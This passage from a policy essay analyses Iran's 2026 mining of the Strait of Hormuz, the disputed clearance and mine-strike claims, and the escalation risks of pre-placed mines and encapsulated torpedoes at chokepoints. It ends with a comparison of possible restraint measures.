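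The convention probably does not apply to this war. Russia never joined, and Plotnikov could not establish with certainty whether Ukraine is bound. He describes the convention in his abstract as very likely customary, but concludes only that it reflects general principles that bind every state, such as distinction and the duty to take precautions. Leaving live mines adrift among merchant ships plainly violates those principles, but they do not specifically require that the mines become harmless at once. A navy with old mines could argue that it had taken every precaution it could.

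Plotnikov proposes that the duty to remove mines after a war should also cover newer weapons. His example is a drone anchored off an enemy coast and programmed to attack a particular kind of warship. The state that left the drone there would have to remove it, which would be possible only if the state could still find it.

### What Iran laid

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait. Iranian boats reportedly began laying mines there in March.

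US officials identified two types of mine, the Maham 3 and the Maham 7, according to CBS News' *Strait of Hormuz dotted with about a dozen Iranian mines*. The Maham 3 is a moored mine with magnetic and acoustic sensors. The Maham 7 has the same kinds of sensor but rests on the seabed, and its shape scatters sonar waves, making it harder for minehunters to find. Its intended targets are medium-sized ships, landing craft and small submarines. CBS News calls the Maham 7 a limpet mine, but that term normally refers to a mine attached to a ship's hull.

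Iran may also own the Chinese EM-52, a more advanced mine that waits on the seabed in up to 200 metres of water and attacks with a rocket. Al Jazeera's *What do we know about sea mines* says that Iran "reportedly" imported it. Like an encapsulated torpedo, this rising mine sends its charge to the target instead of exploding where it lies, but its rocket heads up towards a nearby ship and does not search the surrounding water as a torpedo does. The officials who named the two Maham types did not mention the EM-52, so there is no good evidence that Iran laid any.

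Public estimates of the number of mines range from possibly none to about 80. In March, US officials told CBS News that there were at least a dozen, although another official said there were fewer. Gulf News' *Hormuz Strait tensions* repeated a CNN figure of a "few dozen". On 25 April, Finley, Toropin and McHugh (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines* that it was unclear whether Iran had laid any mines. The Pentagon later said that Iran had laid new ones two days before that report. By 19 May, US forces had identified at least 10, according to CBS News' *U.S. intel assessment says military identified at least 10 mines*. In June, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that there were roughly 80 along several major routes.

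These figures are not all comparable, because the count of mines found by sonar is a minimum, while the June figure is an estimate for a wider area. The Financial Times reported that estimate. i24NEWS's *US conducted secret four-month mission to clear Iranian mines* (2026) summarises the report and also says that Iran acknowledged laying mines in international and Omani waters. It is therefore safe to say that Iran laid mines, but the number remains uncertain. Any mines it laid in the territorial sea of Oman, a neutral state, broke the rule against mining neutral waters.

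Iran could have laid many more mines. Stimson Center's *Five Things to Know About Iranian Minelaying* puts Iran's stock at 2,000 to 6,000. By May, US officials believed that air strikes had destroyed 90 per cent of the stock, according to RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). If both figures are right, Iran still had 200 to 600 mines, at least twice the highest estimate of the number it had laid.

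### The mines Iran could not find

On Friday 10 April, The New York Times, citing unnamed US officials, reported that Iran could not locate all of the mines it had laid in the Strait of Hormuz. News' *Iran unable to locate all mines it laid in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *Iran unable to locate all Strait of Hormuz mines, restricting shipping* attribute the claim to the newspaper, so they do not confirm it independently.

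The officials said that Iran had laid the mines haphazardly and might not have recorded every position. Some mines might also have drifted from their recorded positions. The officials also said that Iran could not remove mines quickly in any case.

The officials' claim is plausible, although they had a reason to make Iran look careless, because the report appeared the day before peace talks in Pakistan. By late March the United States said it had destroyed more than 40 minelaying vessels, and a small-boat crew expecting an air strike has little time to record positions carefully. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that Tehran claimed in August that only it knew where the mines were. The two sides could both be partly right if Iran knew which areas it had mined but not where each mine was by then.

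The mines' positions mattered especially here because Iran used them to choose which ships to endanger. It kept a limited route open for vessels that paid a toll, and semi-official Iranian outlets published charts of safe passages. Because a magnetic or acoustic sensor cannot detect whether a ship has paid, Iran had to protect approved ships by telling them where to sail. In July, the head of the US Navy said the mines were meant to push commercial traffic towards Iran's coast, where Iran could control it and collect tolls (Schuler, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*, 2026).

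This method fails when the minelayer loses track of a mine. A mine adrift in the approved route endangers the ships that Iran has promised to let through, and a warning to shipping cannot give the location of a mine that nobody recorded. The US officials said the open routes remained so limited partly because the mines were laid haphazardly.

### Clearance from April to August

Two American destroyers crossed the Strait of Hormuz on 11 April. Axios' *U.S. warships cross Strait of Hormuz for first time* (2026) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described the crossing as part of a mission to ensure the strait was "fully clear" of Iranian mines. In a Reuters report carried by Deccan Herald, Bryan Clark, a retired US naval officer, estimated that the work could take two or three weeks. Pentagon officials privately told lawmakers to expect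 it to take six months. The United States announced that the main lanes were clear after about four and a half months.

The crews swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane, but only 11 were real mines, US officials said in Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026). The crews thus faced the same base-rate problem as a weapon in a busy strait, but they could inspect an object before acting on it, though each inspection took time. Underwater drones searched with sonar, and a diver might then have to swim to a mine and place a charge on it, according to a retired navy captain quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The teams often worked at night because of the danger of attack.

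*US finds just 11 mines in Hormuz*, published by Vestnik Kavkaza, quotes an Axios report that only a few of the 11 mines were "properly deployed". This fits the April claim of haphazard laying, although both claims come from US officials. The officials did not explain the phrase. The other mines may have failed to moor, failed to arm or landed in the wrong place, and some could still be dangerous.

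The crews also could not assume that any of the mines had expired. An electronic timer controls when a Maham 3 is active, but the public description does not say whether Iran had set the timer to shut the mines down, or when. The new mines of 23 April made this harder to guess, because if Iran gave them the same settings as the March mines, they would have stayed live several weeks longer.

The total of 11 is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 80, or with the "dozens" that Axios' *Trump* (2026) says Iran laid in the same lane. Some of the missing mines may have drifted away, sunk, exploded or lain outside the area searched, and others may never have existed. After 1918, the U.S. Navy could at least compare the mines it swept with the number it had laid. Only Iran might be able to supply that number for the strait. Iran had agreed in a summer memorandum with the United States to remove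 the mines, but the agreement collapsed before Iran did so.

In June, Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) had said the United States would have to depend on allies for the clearance. This seems to have been too pessimistic for the main lanes, since accounts of the operation mention American divers, drones and aircraft, as well as private contractors, but no allied ships.

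### Three descriptions of a cleared strait

President Trump announced on 25 August that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's "International Waters". Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made the narrower claim that his forces had cleared the traffic separation scheme, the lanes that keep ships travelling in opposite directions apart (Schuler, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Officials who confirmed Trump's announcement to Axios also referred only to these lanes.

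On the day Cooper spoke, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advice to merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the same lanes. It kept its mine danger areas in force and rated the overall threat severe.

Cooper's claim and the JMIC's warning are compatible if Cooper meant that his crews had removed every mine they could find. A search can only show the state of the lane that day, and a moored mine outside the lane can break loose a week later and drift in. Nobody can list the mines that remain outside without reliable records of where Iran laid them. Trump's claim is the least convincing of the three, since surveying and clearance were still going on elsewhere in the strait.

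Iran could also lay more mines. On 30 August, Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat* (2026) reported an American strike on two launchers on Iran's Larak Island. According to CENTCOM, Iranian forces there had been preparing to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. The New York Times could not independently confirm this. But Iran had demonstrated such a rocket in 2025, as Stephen notes in *US cleared Hormuz mines*. It released one small, free-floating mine, which would be unlikely to sink a modern tanker but could drift almost anywhere. This rocket only places the mine in the water, whereas the rocket in an EM-52 carries the charge to the ship.

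If customary law binds Iran to the one-hour rule, the hour would start no later than when the mine enters the water. Iran could hardly close the strait with mines that complied unless it kept firing more. Mines that did not comply would have no recorded position from the start.

### Mine strikes that may not have been mine strikes

From September onwards, Iran repeatedly claimed that tankers had hit its mines. CENTCOM rejected one such claim, about a Panama-flagged tanker, and said an Iranian attack had damaged the ship (Schuler, *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*, 2026). On 20 November, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said a tanker had struck mines near the Omani port of Khasab. UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British centre that collects reports from merchant ships, reported that an unidentified projectile had set a tanker on fire eight nautical miles north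 of Khasab (Shafaq News, *Tanker hit naval mines near Oman, IRGC says*, 2026). The two statements probably describe the same ship.

The next day, two American research groups suggested that Iranian drones or cruise missiles could explain some of the earlier explosions, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Reports More Tanker Blasts Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran continued to claim mine strikes into December. On 2 December its navy said a tanker had caught fire after entering a prohibited area with its identification system switched off, according to gCaptain's *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine* (2026). At the start of December, the JMIC said no official or national authority had confirmed any of Iran's mine-strike claims.

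In the 1980s, attribution was difficult because minelayers denied laying mines. In this case, Iran may be reporting a mine strike where there was no mine. It has good reason to, because a mine strike would contradict the American claim that the lanes are clear and let Iran blame the captain for entering forbidden water, much as the 1969 plan for Haiphong called any damage "self inflicted". If a missile hit the ship, someone decided to fire it at that ship on that day, and calling the explosion a mine strike hides that decision.

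Some of Iran's claims could still be true, because it was apparently still trying to lay real mines. On 29 November, American forces destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that CENTCOM said was attempting to do so.

### How much the threat alone kept ships away

Fear of mines affected shipping before anyone could confirm that they were there. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar quoted by Finley and colleagues, said in April that Iran only had to make people believe it had laid mines. If the United States declared the strait clear, she said, Iran could answer that some had not been found. Insurers were by then adding a clause that required shipowners to contact the Iranian authorities for safe passage, although it also covered missiles, drones and seizures. After the August announcement, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *Iran Update, August 31, 2026* (2026) that Iran was trying to revive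 the perception of danger, as Salisbury had expected.

Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed. It had averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025, according to the JMIC. In the last week of November 2026, a tracking site counted 5.4 a day, down from its own pre-crisis count of 84.8. The site counts only ships that broadcast their identity, so it misses those that cross with their transmitters off. CENTCOM's total of vessels that had crossed with its support rose from more than 3,000 at the end of October, according to Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*, to more than 4,000 a month later. That implies roughly 30 a day, less than a quarter of the 2025 average.

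Mines explain only part of this decline, and probably a small part by the autumn. If none of the 4,000 supported crossings ended in a mine strike, and the crossings were independent and followed similar routes, the chance of hitting a mine was probably below one in 1,300 per crossing. The JMIC counted 17 tankers struck in November, when about 1,000 vessels crossed with American support. If all 17 were among those vessels, about one crossing in 60 ended in a strike. None of the 17 strikes has been confirmed as a mine explosion.

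The threat of mines probably mattered more in the spring, when nobody had searched the lanes and shipowners had no record of safe crossings to judge by. Iran was also attacking ships with missiles and drones at the time, so the traffic figures cannot isolate the effect of the mines. The mines most clearly affected where ships went. In May the US military called the normal route "extremely hazardous" because of mines and began directing ships to one farther from Iran that the Navy had spent weeks clearing. At most a few dozen known mines, and possibly far fewer, had made the strait's main lanes unusable for ordinary trade, and Iran could not make the lanes safe again by giving an order.

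## Weapons placed in advance at chokepoints and submarine routes as a crisis risk

Iran laid its mines after the fighting had begun. A navy could instead place long-dwell weapons in a strait or on a submarine route before a war, when laying them is safer and their presence might still prevent the war. The weapons would then be in the water while governments were deciding whether to fight, and a single explosion could affect their decision.

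### The case for laying early

Advocates of early minelaying say that it threatens harm without immediately causing any. *Reconsidering Offensive Mine Warfare* (Richer, 2023) quotes three of them. Mark Howard calls mines "inherently a weapon of deterrence" because the enemy chooses whether to sail into them and so shares responsibility for the result. Michael Pietrucha sees them as a step short of a direct counterattack. Matthew Cancian proposes limited minelaying against China as an option more forceful than diplomacy but less risky than an attack. In 2022, Commander Victor Duenow suggested mining the Yellow Sea and the Pearl River Delta to make China negotiate if the United States intervened over Taiwan (Chan, South China Morning Post).

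A hidden minefield has no deterrent effect until a ship sinks, but announcing it gives the enemy time to look for it. Strachan accepts that openly laid mines can deter an enemy before a war, but he relies on covert ones to restrict the enemy's movements.

The argument about time is stronger, because a weapon already in place does not have to cross defended water. *How to Blunt a PRC Invasion of Taiwan?*, from the commentator CDR Salamander's newsletter, calls surface minelaying in the Taiwan Strait a "suicide mission". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Get Serious About Countering China's Mine Warfare Advantage* cites a scholar at China's National Defense University who would start mining the enemy's main ports and channels about ten days before a blockade took effect. Laying weapons early also reduces the number of crews that must patrol near an enemy's coast during a crisis, where they might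 collide with or fire on the other side's vessels.

### Norway in 1940 and Haiphong in 1972

Richer, a US Navy commander, accepts the case for purely defensive mining, such as protecting Taiwan's shores. He thinks advocates of offensive mining neglect its politics, and he cites two cases in which mining nearly had, or may have had, much larger consequences than its planners wanted.

In the winter of 1939–40 Britain debated whether to mine the waters of neutral Norway, through which German ships carried Swedish iron ore. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, warned Hitler that British control of the route could decide the war. On 26 March he predicted that Britain would try to restrict the trade, and Hitler approved an invasion for early April. The invasion was already under way when Britain laid its first mines on 8 April, but Germany's fear of a British move of this kind had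 helped to cause it. A government that prepares to lay weapons early may therefore provoke its opponent before it has laid any.

The United States mined Haiphong harbour in May 1972, about two weeks before a summit in Moscow at which President Nixon hoped to conclude agreements on nuclear arms. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asked the Communist Party's Central Committee whether to cancel the summit. His adviser Georgy Arbatov later said the committee would have cancelled it if West Germany had not just ratified two treaties that Moscow wanted. The summit went ahead and produced a treaty limiting missile defences.

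Advocates of mining can fairly cite Haiphong too, since Arbatov's account is one man's recollection and the Soviet Union did not respond with force. But Nixon had announced the Haiphong minefield on television, and Soviet captains could wait in port. Howard's point about shared responsibility is much weaker for a submarine crew that has only one way out of its base and does not know a weapon is there.

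### A weapon found in peacetime

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a conflict can escalate without anyone wanting it to. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, perhaps because a machine fails. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not know it has crossed a line that matters to the other side.

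Secretly placing capsules outside a rival's submarine base could cause inadvertent escalation if the rival found one. No well-documented case seems to be public, so the argument depends on what each side would know. Suppose a trawler brings up a capsule in its net. The rival knows that one weapon was there, but not how many others there are, whether they are armed or when they will be. If it has read about plans to mine ports ten days before a blockade, it may conclude that it has ten days at most. That would give it good reason to send its fleet to sea before the exit is blocked. The other side may take those departures as preparation for an attack and arm its remaining capsules before anyone can clear them.

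The navy that laid the capsule could not explain that it was inactive without admitting to having laid it. Its rival would have little reason to believe the same claim about capsules the rival had not yet recovered.

### An attack after the leaders have agreed to stop

Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar problem with Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo. At its reported 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russian leaders could not recall it, they would be trying to negotiate an end to the war with a nuclear strike already on its way. A conventional encapsulated torpedo is far less destructive, but it can remain a danger for months after the negotiations end.

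A sinking after a ceasefire would also be hard to explain. A submarine on patrol rarely transmits, so its navy might not notice for days that it was missing, and might never establish whether it sank before or after the truce. Torpedo damage looks much the same whether a crew or a capsule released the weapon, so the government that lost the submarine could reasonably suspect an enemy captain of breaking the truce. Its opponent could sincerely deny ordering an attack, but would still be responsible if a weapon it had placed earlier sank the submarine.

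### The wrong country's submarine

A barrier may also sink a submarine from a country outside the war if that country operates the same type as the enemy. *Chinese Mine Warfare*, a study for the U.S. Naval War College (Erickson, Goldstein and Murray, 2009), reports that China bought 12 Kilo-class submarines from Russia. Russia and Vietnam also operate Kilos. An American capsule set to attack that class in the South China Sea could therefore sink a submarine belonging to Vietnam or to Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

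Tritten pointed out in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs* that the issue of submarines carrying nuclear missiles involved more than the two superpowers. Britain, France and China also had such submarines by the end of the Cold War, and India has since built some. A neutral government could protect its submarine by telling the warring navies where it was, but the submarine's value depends on keeping its location secret.

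### The 1980s dispute over missile submarines

A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and hides at sea so that its country can retaliate even if an attack destroys its forces on land. An attack submarine hunts ships and other submarines. If a capsule misidentifies a ballistic missile submarine as an attack submarine and sinks it, a conventional weapon will have reduced a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack.

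The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a large conventional war would push leaders towards decisions they did not intend or want, unless both superpowers recognised those pressures and guarded against them. In its 1986 Maritime Strategy, the United States said that its attack submarines would enter and attack the Soviet bastions, the defended home waters where Soviet missile submarines operated, throughout a war (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

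In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen later told Filipoff why he had objected to sinking Soviet missile submarines during the conventional phase of a war. Destroying the missiles that Moscow was keeping for retaliation would have turned that phase into the first phase of a nuclear attack. He feared that the Soviet Union might use a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off. He also feared that the hunt would start too early. Missile submarines were easiest to follow as they left port, so the US Navy might have wanted to rush its own submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, which could have started an unnecessary war.

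Supporters of the strategy thought that the threat would deter a Soviet attack on the West by making such an attack more dangerous. They also expected it to keep Soviet attack submarines at home to guard the bastions. Posen replied that the existence of American attack submarines would keep them there anyway. Bradford Dismukes, who worked at the Center for Naval Analyses in the 1980s, told Filipoff in *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines* that he too opposed hunting missile submarines. Neither side could prove its case, because the war never came and Posen knew of no study of the Soviet archives that settled whether the threat had deterred anyone.

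Posen's alternative was to rely more on the barriers between the Soviet bases and the Atlantic and hold the attack submarines in reserve. CAPTOR suited that plan because a barrier at the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap mainly threatened submarines going out to attack shipping, while Soviet submarines with long-range missiles could stay in the Barents Sea. The barrier also threatened older Soviet missile submarines, whose shorter-range missiles meant they had to cross the gap to reach most American targets. There is no public evidence that CAPTOR could distinguish them from Soviet attack submarines.

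### Open ocean and chokepoints

Horowitz and colleagues think some analysts probably overstate the risk that large numbers of cheap drones will make missile submarines easy to find. A navy has to detect a submarine, classify it, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Small drones carry short-range sensors, run out of power and have trouble passing data to each other underwater. To disarm an opponent, a navy would also have to do all this to every one of the opponent's missile submarines at almost the same time.

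Stefanick agrees that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. He adds that better sensors should help the defender more, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast. Passive sonar also seems to be losing range as submarines become quieter, which would reduce the reach of a capsule that relies on it alone.

A navy needs fewer sensors to watch a chokepoint than to watch open ocean. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through chokepoints to threaten their main targets. Chinese boats would have to cross the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, before their missiles could reach all of the United States. But China can cover the same targets with mobile missiles on land, and either country could protect its submarines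 with decoys, jamming or attacks on the sensors.

These are good reasons to doubt that a barrier could disarm China or Britain, but they are less reassuring about a single sinking. An encapsulated torpedo at a chokepoint avoids two of the difficulties drones face, because it does not have to send data or wait for a distant weapon to arrive. Suppose a country has two of its six missile submarines at sea. Sinking one would halve the force that can retaliate from the ocean, and the country's leaders could not know whether the sinking was a mistake or the start of a campaign. Horowitz and colleagues themselves warn that a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is in danger may put its forces on higher alert or let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons.

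The geography therefore makes the risk greater in the western Pacific than it was in the Atlantic. A barrier across the First Island Chain meant to stop attack submarines would lie on the same route that Chinese missile submarines take to the open ocean. The US Navy also has more reason to want such a barrier because it has fewer attack submarines. By Stefanick's count, it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

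Long-dwell weapons could also make missile submarines safer. Stefanick expects Russia and China to consider defending their bastions with mines, which would free ships and attack submarines for other work. A government that trusts such a defence has less reason to fear a surprise attack on its missile submarines. But its own submarines would have to pass those weapons on every patrol, and a foreign submarine gathering intelligence there in peacetime could set one off.

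### Taiwan and the size of China's stock

The usual estimate of China's stock is 50,000 to 100,000 sea mines. Erickson and colleagues trace the lower number to a 1997 newspaper article and the higher one to a 2001 book, and call both "guesses". Jane's *Chinese Sea Mines* (2014) repeated the range and warned that verifiable information about many of the weapons was scarce. In August 2026 the headline on an article by Kazianis still put the stock at 100,000. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2005 that the country had more than 50,000, but it may have taken the number from foreign estimates. China may have built many mines since then and scrapped many old ones, so the range is a poor guide to its current stock.

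How fast China could lay its mines probably matters more than exactly how many it has. The National Interest's *China's Secret Weapon In a War Against America* describes a study from China's National Defense University in which China lays 5,000 to 7,000 mines in the first four to six days of a blockade of Taiwan and another 7,000 afterwards. The total of 12,000 to 14,000 is between 12 and 28 per cent of the estimated stock. American bombers took four and a half months to lay about 12,000 mines off Japan in 1945.

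China's AJX002, an underwater drone unveiled in September 2025, can carry up to 20 mines about 1,000 nautical miles, according to Asia Times. Laying 5,000 mines would take 250 trips, so ships and aircraft would have to lay most of them, in full view. The drone is better suited to secretly placing a few mines in distant channels. OODA Loop's *China's drone-laid mines aim to trap US in a Taiwan war* cites a South China Morning Post report that a Chinese military magazine suggested using the drone around Japan's Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines. Mines there would threaten two American allies before either had joined the war, though the magazine's suggestion is not an official plan.

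The Taiwan Strait averages about 60 metres deep and has banks as shallow as 20 metres, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. Ordinary bottom and moored mines work well in such water, but encapsulated torpedoes make more sense in the deeper channels through the island chain. *China's 'Undersea Sentries'* (Erickson, Goldstein and Murray, 2007) describes a Chinese proposal to block each of those channels with mobile mines to keep out American nuclear submarines, and a Chinese researcher who wanted a weapon like CAPTOR. The paper also cites articles that discussed nuclear-armed mines for use against submarines, but it found no direct evidence of a programme to build them.

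Taiwan has the best case for laying mines early, because mines off its own beaches mainly threaten an invading fleet. War on the Rocks' *Delay, Disrupt, Degrade* argues that such mines would slow a landing and push ships into corridors covered by Taiwan's missiles, but would be less useful against a blockade. Tian (2024), writing from the Chinese side in *Mine Countermeasure Operations in a Cross-Strait Island Landing Campaign*, concedes that clearing mines takes large resources.

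If Taiwan waits for an invasion before laying mines, its minelayers may not survive, but if it lays armed mines during a crisis, it endangers its own trade and may convince Beijing that time is running out. About half of the world's container traffic passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to a 2023 statement by the US Secretary of State that Richer quotes.

### What restraint would prevent and cost

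States could limit these weapons in at least four ways without banning them.

| Restraint | Harm it would prevent | Military cost | Whether others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable weapons only | Attacks before a government has decided to fight | Jamming could leave the barrier inactive | Hardly, since a weapon looks the same before and after its arming order |
| Short lives | Attacks long after a ceasefire | More laying trips | Partly, by testing sample timers ashore |
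| Declared areas | Attacks on neutral vessels that stay out | The enemy knows where to search | Partly, since one weapon found outside proves a breach |
| Incident hotline | Retaliation for an attack that nobody ordered | The owner has to admit that the weapon was there | The line is easy to test, but not the truth of a message |

A rule that allowed only controllable weapons would be most useful before a war. It is technically realistic for both sides, since China reportedly has mines that coded sound signals can switch off for friendly vessels and back on for hostile ones. But once a navy had armed its weapons, they could sink a missile submarine or a neutral submarine as easily as any other. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to examine the weapons' receivers and codes, which no navy is likely to allow.

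Limiting how long a weapon can operate would limit how long it could remain dangerous after a ceasefire. Erickson and colleagues list operating lives of one to four years for Chinese mines, so a limit of a few months would be a large reduction.

Weapons with short lives must be replaced often, which makes discovery before a war more likely. If each laying trip has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, a navy that lays its barrier once a year has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, while one that returns every month has a chance of about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Limiting the weapons to short lives therefore suits wartime better than a long crisis, unless the navy waits until the fighting starts to lay them.

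States have declared danger areas before. In November 1914 Britain announced a war zone in the North Sea and used pilots to guide merchant ships along safe routes. A submarine captain can also avoid a declared area without revealing the submarine's position. A declaration is therefore the best available protection for neutral submarines, and it would also give the barrier some deterrent effect.

States could also agree on areas where nobody lays weapons, such as the bastions. Stefanick quotes a study of Chinese strategy which suggests that the United States may have to limit its operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear war. This would be a serious disadvantage for the United States, because Chinese attack submarines could shelter in the same waters. An exclusion zone would also not protect a missile submarine that left it to cross the island chain. To protect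 that submarine, the United States would have to leave a channel open, which attack submarines could also use.

A hotline might prevent retaliation after a sinking, though not the sinking itself. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea at their 1972 summit, which was nearly cancelled over the mining of Haiphong. The agreement gave their navies a regular way to discuss dangerous encounters, mainly those involving surface ships and aircraft. A hotline for long-dwell weapons would be harder to use, because the officer who answered the call might not know that a capsule had fired.

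A designer could reduce this problem with a small buoy that floated up after the torpedo's release and transmitted the time and place. The owner could then quickly confirm that no crew had broken a ceasefire, and the other side could receive the signal directly. In wartime, the buoy would reveal the barrier after its first shot, so a navy would probably accept it only if it could switch the buoy on when the fighting stopped. That would require sending the weapon another order, which it might not receive.
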